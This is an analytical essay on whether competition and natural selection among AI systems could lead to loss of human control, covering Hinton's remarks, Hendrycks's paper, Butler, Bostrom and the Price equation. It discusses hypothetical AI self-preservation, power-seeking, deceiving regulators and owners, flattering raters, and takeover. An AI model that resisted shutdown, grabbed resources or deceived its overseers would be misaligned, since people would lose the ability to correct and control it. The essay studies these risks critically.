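# Competition and natural selection among AI systems as an argument for loss of control

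## What natural selection requires, and what it would mean for AI systems

The selection argument is the claim that competition among varied AI systems will spread self-interested or power-seeking ones until people lose control. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues briefly in talks and interviews that once AI systems have some self-interest and compete for resources, evolution will favour the most competitive ones and people will lose out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues a related case at length. An older argument, that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather power, raises a similar worry without relying on evolution.

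The debate is over whether selection acts on AI systems at all and, separately, whether it favours traits that are bad for people. Selection can act without favouring such traits, as when dog breeders select strongly and mostly get dogs that suit them. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher and critic of the selection argument, likewise argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection among AIs does not by itself make them selfish or dangerous, because the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

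### Evolution as an analogy and as a process

Writers on AI use the word "evolution" both for the training of a single system and for change across a population of systems. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. Over a long run, this produces behaviour that nobody wrote down, much as evolution produced the behaviour of animals, but a single network in training has no competitors and does not reproduce. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) takes the comparison further and treats gradient descent in large networks as a kind of variation and selection among the network's own parts. The paper still distinguishes this adaptation inside one system from evolution across a population of complete systems.

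The selection argument concerns populations. Many AI systems exist at once, they differ, and people (or the systems themselves) copy, extend and imitate some of them more than others. Better training would address a different worry, that a training run may leave one model with an unintended drive to acquire resources. Hendrycks contrasts his view with that one, arguing that a developer who trains a perfectly well-behaved system does nothing to stop a competitor from releasing a less well-behaved one and taking the market. The two worries overlap in practice, since most new variants come from training, and a company that trains twenty versions and keeps the best one is already selecting from a small population.

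### The Lewontin conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do so. Biologists and philosophers have since written many versions of this list, and *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) finds that they share a core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness. These conditions don't refer to genes or even to living things, which is why people consider applying them to software.

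The three conditions have known counterexamples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects. A population can evolve even though every variant leaves the same average number of offspring, if one variant breeds twice as fast. A population can also meet all three conditions without changing, because selection holds several variants in balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha noticed a subtler gap. Even if cautious AI models have more successors than reckless ones, and tend to have cautious successors, caution may not spread if the cautious models with the most successors are the ones that developers redesign from scratch each time. For a trait to spread by selection, there must be a link between how many successors a system leaves and what those successors are like.

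Hendrycks gives a stricter version in an appendix, following Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must be part of the reason its bearers propagate more. If a model spreads because it is cheap and also happens to flatter its users, flattery spreads too, but it does not meet this condition, because an equally cheap model that did not flatter would spread just as well.

Hendrycks calls the heredity condition "retention" and thinks it requires only that each generation of AI systems resembles the last, whether because developers modify an earlier version, reuse its architecture and training data, or build systems that imitate its behaviour. The philosophy of biology mostly supports him, since evolutionary change requires similarity across generations rather than exact copying. How far present AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection is a disputed empirical question.

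### Individuals, generations and copies

Several things could count as an individual in a population of AI systems, whereas in a population of rabbits the individual is obvious. Each choice implies its own definition of a copy and a generation.

| Individual | Copy | Generation | What fitness would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of weights (the numbers that training produces and that fix how a model behaves) | An exact duplicate of the file | A new model that developers build from the old one, or with its help | Computing time that people devote to running it |
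| A fine-tuned version (a model with further training for a narrower job) | The same version, or a close variant of it | A round of further training | How many later versions start from it |
| A running agent (a model at work, with instructions, memory and tools) | Another agent with the same set-up | A new set-up that borrows from an earlier one | How many such agents run, and for how long |
| A product line (successive releases under one name) | A rival's imitation, or a release that keeps most of the old design | A release | Users, revenue and imitators |

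Whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection can depend on what counts as an individual. Millions of agents may run on one set of weights, and if the weights are the individual, the population is one, with no variation for selection to work on. But the agents differ in their instructions, memories and tools, all of which people can copy and alter within minutes, so counting each agent as an individual gives a varied population of millions. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term broadly to cover AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a reply, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) urge regulators to examine the whole agentic system around a model as well as the model.

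Hendrycks's example from software shows how ambiguous the unit of selection can be. Internet Explorer once dominated the web but lost its users to better browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. By then Microsoft had moved on to Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Edge competes with Chrome as a product, but in terms of code it is closer to being Chrome's offspring. An argument about AI evolution can go wrong by switching between such units, for instance by treating the fast turnover of running agents as proof that their underlying weights are evolving fast.

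### The Price equation

George Price published a formula in 1970 that makes these conditions exact. It gives the change in a population's average trait over one generation:

W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of a trait in one individual, such as the fraction of shutdown requests an agent resists, and w is the number of successors that individual leaves. Z and W are the population averages of z and w. ΔZ is the change in Z from one generation to the next, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and E is the average over the population.

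Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the formula in two moves that are easy to follow in words. First give each type a weight according to how many successors it leaves, and take the average trait again. Any shift comes from selection, and the covariance measures it; this is the selection term. Then let the successors differ from their parents, through mutation or redesign, and average once more. The further shift is the transmission term. (Philosophers use "natural selection" sometimes for the first term alone and sometimes for Darwin's whole cycle, inheritance included.)

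Dividing both sides of the Price equation by average fitness, W, gives the form in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, where the covariance involves fitness relative to the average. An AI product whose use doubles while its rivals' use triples has below-average fitness, and its share of total use falls.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any population, so it cannot predict anything by itself. It is useful for separating the causes of a change. If a new law led every developer to train resistance to shutdown out of its next release, the average would fall steeply, but the entire change would appear in the transmission term and none of it would be due to selection. Mutation in organisms is random and more often harmful than helpful, whereas AI developers redesign successors on purpose, increasingly with help from AI systems.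 A successor can also start with what its predecessor learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stresses this difference from biology in its account of the work on evolvable AI, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a model to examine how it affects the speed of adaptation. Rapid change among AI systems is therefore poor evidence of selection on its own, because engineers could be responsible for all of it.

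Harris shows how much the outcome of selection depends on the transmission term. Without mutation, average fitness cannot fall, and each generation's gain equals the variance in fitness divided by its average, which is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. Harris then replaces mutation with design. AI programs write their own successors, and a program's fitness is the computing power people allocate to its descendants. Average fitness can now fall, and a single line of programs, each designing a worse successor, can decline to zero fitness. To recover a rise towards the highest reachable fitness, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. The model is a first sketch that leaves out communication between AIs, but it shows that competition alone does not ensure that fitter systems accumulate,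 because their advantages must also be passed on.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that one variant makes up 1% of a population of AI agents and multiplies 10% faster per round than the rest. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. The variant reaches half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. Its share is about 9% after 24 rounds and 99% after 96.

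The variant's share grows by a tenth of a percentage point in the first round and by about 2.4 points in a round near the halfway mark. Its advantage is the same throughout, but the covariance in the Price equation is small when nearly the whole population is one type and largest when the population is mixed. Someone watching only the early rounds would therefore see almost no change. The 48 rounds would take 48 years if each round were a yearly release, or about seven weeks if agents were cloned daily. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, the same change would take about 460 rounds.

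If developers catch the trait in 5% of the variant's successors each round and turn those back into the ordinary kind, the variant levels off at 45% of the population. If they catch one in eleven or more, it dwindles. In both cases the variant still multiplies 10% faster than the ordinary kind, but imperfect inheritance cancels the gain.

An advantageous variant spreads less reliably in real populations than in this one. Chance can eliminate it while only a few copies exist. Its advantage can also shrink as it becomes more common. For example, a dishonest trading agent might gain less from lying once others have learned to check its claims.

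### Fitness, self-interest and selfishness

Fitness is how much a variant spreads or persists relative to others, regardless of what it wants or intends. Hendrycks illustrates the difference between fitness and intention with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Harris likewise treats an AI program's choice of successor as a mechanical fact about the program, and thinks it unhelpful here to talk about the program's intentions. Conversely, a model that badly wanted to survive and let its developers notice might well have low fitness, because they would delete it.

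Hinton's "self-interest" and Hendrycks's "selfish" mean different things. Hinton means a system's disposition to favour its own continuation and resources. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks's examples include AI that automates a task and leaves people without work, and technologies that make it harder for users to stop using them. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, defines selfishness in much the same way as Hendrycks.

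A system can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without being self-interested in Hinton's. An accounting program that displaces a thousand clerks is selfish by Hendrycks's definition, though it may let anyone switch it off. So is an agent that accepts deletion so that ten copies of itself can run, much as a worker bee that dies defending the hive protects the genes it shares with its relatives. Hendrycks writes that selfishness need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking, and that these can even lower fitness. His broad definition makes it easier to show that competition favours selfish AI, since so much successful technology already qualifies. It also makes that result less alarming, because a further argument is needed to show that such systems would resist correction.

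### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that shape their future. An agent that briefly escapes its test environment doesn't qualify if engineers can find it and shut it down. Loss of control can also happen without a sudden seizure of power. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies hand over decisions one at a time because AI makes them faster and more cheaply. People stop overseeing the systems after months without an error, and the systems become embedded in power grids and finance, where switching them off would do great damage, even though somebody may still have the formal authority to do it.

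Loss of control can be described using the two terms of the Price equation. People control the selection term while they decide which systems get computing power and users, and they have some control over the transmission term while they can redesign the next version. In Harris's model, people still control selection even after AI systems have taken over the design of their successors. Hendrycks doubts that people would keep any useful control over selection, because a firm that must match its competitors has little real choice about which systems to run.

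## Hinton's claim that competing superintelligences would evolve self-interest

Hinton made the selection argument in a June 2024 television interview, which BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* reports. He imagined two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one grabs more data centres because it knows that processing data with more of them can make it smarter. The chatbots are then in competition, and Hinton concluded that "the most competitive one wins, and we will be left in the dust".

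Hinton also suggested that the self-interest might come from a kind of self-preservation that companies already build into chatbots to keep them working when a data centre has problems. He said that "as soon as they've got self-interest, you'll get evolution kicking in". But keeping a service running through a power cut is very different from wanting more data centres, and BNN Bloomberg reports no explanation of how one would lead to the other.

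### What Hinton has said, and when

In 2023, Hinton was already warning that AI systems might try to take control, but he often gave a simpler reason than competition among them. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* reports that at the Collision conference in Toronto that June, he said AI models might become smarter than people and "may well develop the goal of taking control". Some of his remarks about evolution that year didn't depend on AI systems competing either. MIT Sloan and the New Statesman report talks in which he called humanity a possible passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, meaning that biological minds evolved far enough to build the digital minds that may replace them. Aldred's *New Hinton Interview* transcribes a 2023 interview in which he compared designing a learning algorithm to designing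 the principle of evolution, since engineers write the algorithm but don't fully understand the networks it produces.

By February 2024, Hinton had added competition to his argument. Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, wrote about the Romanes Lecture that Hinton gave at Oxford that month. In Gardels's account, which is not in Hinton's own words, competing superintelligences will undergo a "survival-of-the-fittest" culling, the one that grabs the most resources will be the smartest, and the need to preserve themselves will push the most intelligent systems to be the most aggressive. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) seems to conflict with this account. It reports Hinton as saying that digital intelligence does not evolve and should therefore be less prone to religion and wars.

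The two reports are consistent if Hinton was describing two situations. Present AI systems did not evolve, so they lack the tribal instincts that people inherited, but they could acquire similar ones if they began to compete. He made this argument in January 2025 on the British radio station LBC, in an interview available as LBC's *'Godfather of AI' predicts it will take over the world* (2025). According to Aldred's transcript, he began with the condition "If there's ever evolutionary competition between super intelligences". In his scenario, several superintelligences realise that more data centres would make them smarter, and one has a slight desire for more copies of itself. They end up competing and acquire the nasty traits that people have because their ancestors lived in small bands of warring chimpanzees. LBC's own report lists these traits as intense loyalty within the group, a desire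 for strong leaders and a willingness to "do in" outsiders.

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, quotes a blunter remark by Hinton: "As soon as evolution [of AI] kicks in, we're fucked". Hinton was talking to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Demis Hassabis and the AI company DeepMind. Garton Ash does not date the conversation or give Hinton's reasoning, and an editor added the words in brackets. But Hinton was probably thinking of the same argument as in the 2024 interview, because the phrasing is very similar.

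Hinton returned to the chimpanzee comparison in late May 2026, at the Sana AI Summit in New York. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he again traced human tribalism to competition between warring bands, but this time the competitors in his warning about AI were the companies that build it.

That autumn Hinton often argued that AI could take control without appealing to evolution. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a September interview with *The Atlantic* in which Hinton imagined an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live better, but it might still take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff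 done". The danger in this example comes entirely from the subgoals that a system works out for itself, with no rival AI involved.

### The argument, premise by premise

No single talk contains the whole argument, but the interviews from 2024 to 2026 supply these steps:

1. An AI agent that can set its own subgoals will try to stay in operation and gain more control, because both help with almost any task.
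2. Some AI systems come to have a degree of self-interest, and one has slightly more of it than its rivals.
3. The more self-interested system takes more data centres.
4. With more data centres it learns from more data, becomes more capable, and gets better at acquiring still more.
5. The most competitive system wins, and later systems take after the winners.
6. The winners are far more intelligent than people and put their own interests first, so people lose control.

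Hinton defended the opening step on LBC by comparing an AI agent to a traveller. Someone who wants to get to America has the subgoal of getting to the airport, and an agent that can form subgoals will soon notice that having more control helps with every goal people give it. In a 2026 podcast interview discussed in the essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he applied the same reasoning to survival, arguing that an AI will adopt the subgoal of continuing to exist because it cannot do its task otherwise. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. It concerns what a single agent would conclude by reasoning, so it would apply even if there were only one AI in the world.

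In Hinton's argument, selection acts only once systems differ in how self-interested they are, so evolution does not explain where self-interest comes from. In 2024 he traced its first appearance to engineers who make chatbots robust, and in 2025 he simply supposed that one system has a slight desire for more copies of itself. This is a legitimate way to argue about selection, since biologists also begin with variants that arose for other reasons. But the evolutionary part of his argument gives doubters no reason to think that AI systems will start to favour themselves.

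Having survival as a subgoal is also different from being self-interested. An agent that stays in operation only to finish a user's work should accept being replaced by a newer model that would finish it better, while a self-interested agent would object. Hinton's reasoning about subgoals leads to the first kind of agent, but his two chatbots are of the second kind. Competition might produce the second kind if agents that value survival for its own sake outlast agents that stay in operation only for their users, but Hinton does not argue this step by step.

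Another difficulty is that selection needs variation, which reasoning about subgoals tends to remove. If every sufficiently intelligent system concludes that it should gather data centres, all of them will try, but Hinton's example requires some systems to draw this conclusion more strongly than others. He must therefore assume that training produces such differences, which is plausible enough because companies train their models differently.

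Hinton mostly relies on the difference in intelligence to argue for the final step, in which people lose out. He asks audiences how many examples they know of something much less intelligent controlling something much more intelligent. On LBC he compared people to three-year-olds nominally in charge of an adult, who could get them to hand over power by promising a week of free candy. This explains how a superintelligence could take control if it wanted to, but not whether one that had won a contest against other AIs would want to. People might be irrelevant to that contest, or useful allies in it.

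### A contest or evolution?

Two chatbots can compete for data centres with little or no evolution. Suppose the first has a self-interest score of 0.2, the second has a score of 0.1, and each runs on ten data centres. The average score per data centre is 0.15. If the first chatbot grows to thirty data centres while the second stays at ten, the average rises to 0.175. If the first takes over all the data centres, the average reaches 0.2 and stops rising. Selection has then replaced one chatbot with the other, but neither has become more self-interested. In the Price equation, the selection term falls to zero when the second chatbot disappears.

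For self-interest to keep growing, the winner has to produce successors that differ from it, those differences have to pass to their own successors, and the contest has to be repeated. If the self-interest scores of new copies varied by 0.01 in either direction and the most self-interested copy took over each time, the population would go from 0.2 to 0.3 in ten rounds. This cumulative process gave chimpanzees and people their instincts over a great many generations. Hinton's 2025 version comes closer to it than his 2024 version, because a system that tries to make more copies of itself can have descendants, whereas a chatbot that takes over data centres only gets bigger.

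Hinton's own account of digital minds makes this kind of evolution harder. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) explains that digital computers can run exactly the same model on physically different machines, which makes the model immortal. Hinton often adds that copies can look at different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections. This is an enormous advantage in learning, but copies that keep averaging their changes stay alike, and selection cannot act on a population of identical copies. The evolution he fears would have to happen among models from different developers, or among copies that stop sharing what they learn.

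It is also uncertain how often small leads turn into victories. Two systems of equal size stay equal if they grow at the same rate. If one grows only slightly faster, it may need hundreds of rounds to take nearly all the data centres. Hinton expects the process to speed up, because each new data centre makes the leader smarter and so better at getting the next. That acceleration weakens if each extra data centre adds less intelligence than the last. Owners can also intervene, since today a chatbot gets a data centre only when a company assigns it one.

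Hinton's argument could hold without evolution. A single slightly self-interested system that got far enough ahead could displace people in one round of competition, without any descendants. The outcome would then depend on the goals that system started with, and the comparison with warring chimpanzees would no longer apply, because there would be no rival groups between which loyalty and hostility could evolve.

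Hinton has made this argument a few sentences at a time, in reply to interviewers. He does not say what counts as one competitor (a model, a running copy or a company's whole fleet), how successors come to differ, how large an advantage being "a bit more self-interested" gives, or whether the process would take weeks or decades. He has not given a probability for this route. The 50% he gave Mallaby was for human extinction from any cause involving AI, and he said he chose it because he had no idea how to estimate the real number. Lichtenberg gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% within 30 years. Hendrycks, whose 2023 paper quotes Hinton, supplies many of the missing details, though his argument differs in important ways.

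### From competing AI systems to competing companies

In the 2024 interview, Hinton described two races. The first was between AI companies, and if Microsoft or Google pulled out, the others would keep going. He used this to explain why companies spent so little on safety, when he thought they should devote 20% to 30% of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control. The second race was between the chatbots, and he said it would produce self-interested AI.

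By 2026 Hinton's explanation rested mostly on the race between companies. At the Sana summit he said that companies were competing to make the smartest possible AI, and that this would lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us". On the podcast he said that companies have a legal duty to try to maximise profits for shareholders and no comparable duty to avoid wiping out humanity. In an autumn 2026 interview with *The Guardian*, he criticised company leaders for releasing ever more powerful models in pursuit of supremacy and market share, as relayed in Romanian by Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

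This argument is different and in one respect stronger, because companies plainly exist, compete and decide which models to build, so Hinton no longer has to assume that an AI system already wants anything. But the chimpanzee analogy fits it less well. Among warring bands, the competitors themselves became tribal. If companies are the competitors, a strict analogy would predict ruthless companies, and Hinton would need a further explanation for why the AI they sell would become ruthless too.

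Hinton mainly blames neglect. He said at the summit that everyone is going for more intelligence and hardly anyone is working on whether these beings will care about people. If neglect is the problem, results will vary with the training, some models will turn out well, and more money for research could improve the rest. But if the market rewards systems that put themselves first, a well-behaved model will lose ground to its rivals however much its developer spent on it. Hinton's remarks about companies support the claim of neglect much better than the claim that the market selects for self-interest.

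Lichtenberg also reports an objection from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, who replied that researchers are building "interactive fiction", not creating beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus were right. The selection argument would be less affected, because a program can spread because of how it behaves, even if it has no experiences. A system that reliably acquired data centres would be equally hard to compete with whether or not it had an inner life. Marcus's point does count against assuming that such a system would develop desires of its own.

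### AI that cares for people as a mother does

When Hinton asks for examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, he usually gives the example of a baby and its mother. In the LBC interview he mentioned it almost as an aside, adding that evolution had put a lot of work into allowing the baby to control the mother. eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* reports that by August 2025 he was proposing that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI models, so that the models would really care about people even after becoming more powerful than them. In December he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

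Hinton has continued to call for benevolent AI. Egan's *Godfather of AI* quotes him as saying at a Las Vegas conference in August 2026, "We have to figure out how to make them benevolent," and reports that he thought people might manage this because they were still in control. He has also said that nobody will stop the development of AI, and he called a benevolent superintelligence the only hope on a podcast transcribed in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he suggested that AI systems' care for people should endure even if the systems become able to modify their own programming. The article notes that researchers have no reliable method for producing such care.

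Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the AI company World Labs, spoke on the same panel in Las Vegas and criticized "doomerism" and "fear-mongering". Egan reports that she objected to the tone of the debate, including utopian talk, and not to the maternal proposal itself. However, she also called AI a double-edged tool that does harm if people misuse it. That view is hard to reconcile with the proposal, because it puts the responsibility for care on the people who use AI and gives little reason to try to make AI love them.

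*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* objects more directly that an AI reaches self-preservation by its own reasoning but cares about people only because developers trained it to, so self-preservation will win whenever the two conflict. That inference is hasty, because a subgoal such as self-preservation matters to an agent only because it serves some further goal. If an AI most wants people to do well, it has reason to keep itself running while that helps them and to accept shutdown when it doesn't. The objection holds only for an AI that cares weakly about people or has come to value survival for its own sake.

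Competition is a harder problem for the proposal. A maternal chatbot in Hinton's 2024 example would leave a data centre alone when a hospital needed the power, and a less caring rival would take the data centre. By Hinton's reasoning, the rival would then get smarter and win. One careful company is therefore not enough, and neither is a majority of them, since even a rare variant can take over a population if it keeps a small advantage. Every serious competitor would have to be caring, or people would have to ensure that caring systems get more resources than uncaring ones.

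Maternal care spread in nature because a mother who looks after her baby helps to pass on her own genes, including the genes for caring. The comparison with mothers doesn't help here, because people are not the offspring of AI systems in this sense, and a system that looks after them does not thereby make more copies of itself. It would do so only if people rewarded it with computing power and customers, which they can do for as long as they decide where those go. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead proposes building AI that predicts and advises but never acts on its own, an idea Hinton also finds promising. Such an AI would not grab data centres, but it too would have to compete in the market with agents that can do the work themselves.

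Even if the care lasted, people might not stay in control. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that a very benevolent superintelligence would still push people out of the way when its mission made that essential. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night but can't dismiss her or overrule her about medicine. People in a world run by devoted AI mothers would therefore still have lost control, though that world would be far kinder than the one Hinton expects competition to produce.

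## Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI systems

### Butler and Bostrom

Writers began applying Darwin's theory to machines within four years of *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, which published it as *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler argued that machines descend from earlier machines, as the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people would eventually become the inferior race. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would long depend on people to build, feed and repair them. Yet he ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He developed the same ideas in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, according to a later article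 in *The Press*.

Butler also wrote that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. Machines therefore gain power over people by being useful to them. In his story, the future machines have no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and people lose control without any machine intending it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less confident that people's successors would be so admirable. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he asked what might happen if digital minds, including copies of human minds, competed freely. They might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nobody conscious was left. Or they might stay conscious but give up humour, play, art and love, since an agent that devotes resources to these has less left for growth. Either way, they would lose most of what makes life worth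 living, even if they were hostile to nobody. Bostrom thought that preventing this in the long run would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

### The two premises

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, shares Bostrom's worry about free competition and adds that it favours selfish AI systems. He wrote most of his paper in 2022, but said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he held it back until companies were visibly racing, so that people would find it more plausible. When the interviewer asked whether "evolution" was just a metaphor for market forces, Hendrycks replied that he meant it more literally, because AI agents could go through so many rounds of competition so quickly that the agents themselves would change.

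Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures. He also argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that AI development is not one of the exceptions. From these premises, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In his lecture slides, he goes further, claiming that advanced AIs "will be selfish" and that natural selection makes some misalignment (a gap between what AI systems pursue and what people want) inevitable.

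The premises support each other. If selfish agents take control away from people, people have less say over which agents spread, so selfish agents spread more easily. But this feedback must start while people are still choosing which agents spread, so the argument depends heavily on whether competition favours selfishness at that stage.

Hendrycks illustrates what would have to go right with an optimistic story about a fictional laboratory called OpenMind, which discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence, sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals, and stays trustworthy despite its power. In that case, the designers' intentions determine what AI is like. Hendrycks finds the story highly improbable, and he is surely right. But there are possibilities between a benevolent monopoly and unregulated competition. Several companies could compete under laws that limit what they may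 release, and his own remedies depend on something like this.

Hendrycks supports the claim that selection tends to produce selfishness mainly with examples from animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are ready to mate sooner, and by one estimate this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. He also uses the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that a population of altruists is unstable, because a few selfish individuals can exploit the rest and leave more offspring. Boudry, who rejects Hendrycks's conclusion, agrees in Quillette that selection is a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things.

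Natural selection has also produced cooperation, as in sterile worker ants and vampire bats that feed hungry companions. Hendrycks answers that the mechanisms behind it, including reciprocity and kinship, would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other but not with people. By contrast, *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do.

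Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent AI systems would be more moral. This hope assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that people would benefit if AI systems applied those truths, and that the systems would act on them. He thinks it would be reckless to count on all three. For example, an AI might conclude that it should maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings, and then replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

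### How AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions

Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because people will adapt models to their own needs, armies will want agents for defence, and companies will want agents that make money. Variety is also useful because a group of different models usually makes fewer errors than a single model. He adds that people would eventually contribute little to such a group, just as toddlers wouldn't improve a jury of adults. However, competition could not change how readily agents accept shutdown if every company's agents were the same in this respect, even if it changed their prices and skills.

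Hendrycks's main text sets a loose condition for inheritance, resemblance between generations, which AI systems easily meet. The stricter conditions in his appendix also require the variation to persist without "developmental bias", roughly meaning that the process of making successors does not itself push the trait in one direction. AI developers introduce such a bias whenever they deliberately redesign a model, for example by training it to flatter users less. Hendrycks presents the stricter conditions as sufficient but not necessary for evolution, so AI systems could still evolve without meeting them, though the outcome would then depend on whether selection is stronger than redesign.

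Differences in fitness are the easiest condition to show, because people plainly copy and adopt some products more than others. When TikTok succeeded, for example, its competitors began to offer addictive short clips too.

The three conditions are so easy to meet that they establish little by themselves. Hendrycks lists ten things that meet them, among them languages, musical genres, car designs and political parties, and does not claim that all are dangerous. Cars are not agents, and political parties can't exist without people. He therefore says the danger depends on the intensity of selection, which is greater when AI systems adapt quickly, vary a lot and compete hard. He regards this as an advantage over other accounts of AI risk, because selection is certain to occur and only its strength is in doubt. However, he offers no way to measure intensity and no estimate of how intense selection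 must be to defeat people's efforts to control it, so the premise that selection may dominate AI development depends on a judgement about how fierce competition will be.

### The traits that Hendrycks expects to spread

Eyes evolved separately in many branches of life because sight is useful almost everywhere. Hendrycks suggests that usefulness, apparent usefulness, self-preservation and power-seeking might recur among AI systems in the same way.

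AI systems spread when people adopt them, so a system that only seems useful can spread too. Developers train AI models by rewarding answers that human judges consider true. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a manager's favourite plan will fail. If the manager rates its answers, praising the plan may earn a better rating than telling the truth. Of the harmful traits Hendrycks predicts, this tendency to tell people what they want to hear is the best supported, because predicting it requires no assumption about the model's goals. But it is very different from resisting human control.

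To argue that selection favours self-preservation, Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives. He suggests that an AI could make itself harder to switch off by arguing that an off-switch makes it less reliable, or by making its operators depend on it. The comparison applies equally to software that does nothing to protect itself, such as a thirty-year-old payroll program that a company keeps because replacing it would be expensive. Selection would favour active self-preservation only if some systems tried to make themselves hard to remove and succeeded without putting buyers off.

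Hendrycks argues that power-seeking will spread because an agent with more influence and resources is better at achieving its creator's goals. If an advertising agent persuades its owner to give it a larger budget and then doubles sales, the owner will want more agents like it. But if the agent refuses to give the budget back, the owner has a reason to get rid of it. Hendrycks's reasoning therefore supports the spread of agents that gain power for their owners, but a further argument is needed to show that the owners would be unable to take that power back.

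### A firm that tells its AI not to get caught

Hendrycks imagines that companies will give their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company replaces this limit with "don't get caught breaking the law", or lets its agent risk getting caught when the fines would be no larger than the profits. Its agent has all the options of a law-abiding agent, and can also break the law on the rare occasions when that helps. It will therefore tend to do better, and companies that use such agents will gain on those that don't. A shorter essay, reposted by Ethical Psychology (2023), uses the examples of stealing trade secrets and deceiving regulators.

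The extra freedom to break the law helps only an agent that can judge when to use it. Suppose an offence would earn $1 million and the only penalty is a $20 million fine. The offence pays on average only if the chance of detection is below 5%. An agent that thinks the chance is 3% when it is really 10% will lose an average of $1 million per offence, and its owner would do better with an agent that never breaks the law. The example is therefore more worrying for very capable systems than for mediocre ones. The authorities could also make offending less profitable by raising the fine. If it were $100 million, the offence would pay only when the chance of detection was below 1%.

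The two agents differ because people gave them different instructions. An agent that avoids getting caught is doing what its owner asked, and the owner can change the instruction. Competition in this example favours ruthless companies with obedient tools, which is bad for the public but is not loss of control. To argue for loss of control, Hendrycks supposes that companies will gradually stop checking their agents' work, and that the most successful agents will also manipulate their overseers. This is a reasonable worry, since an agent that can deceive a regulator can probably deceive its owner too. But companies are harmed when their agents deceive them, even if they profit when the agents deceive regulators, so they have a strong reason to find and remove agents that deceive their owners.

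### From Deep Blue to deep learning

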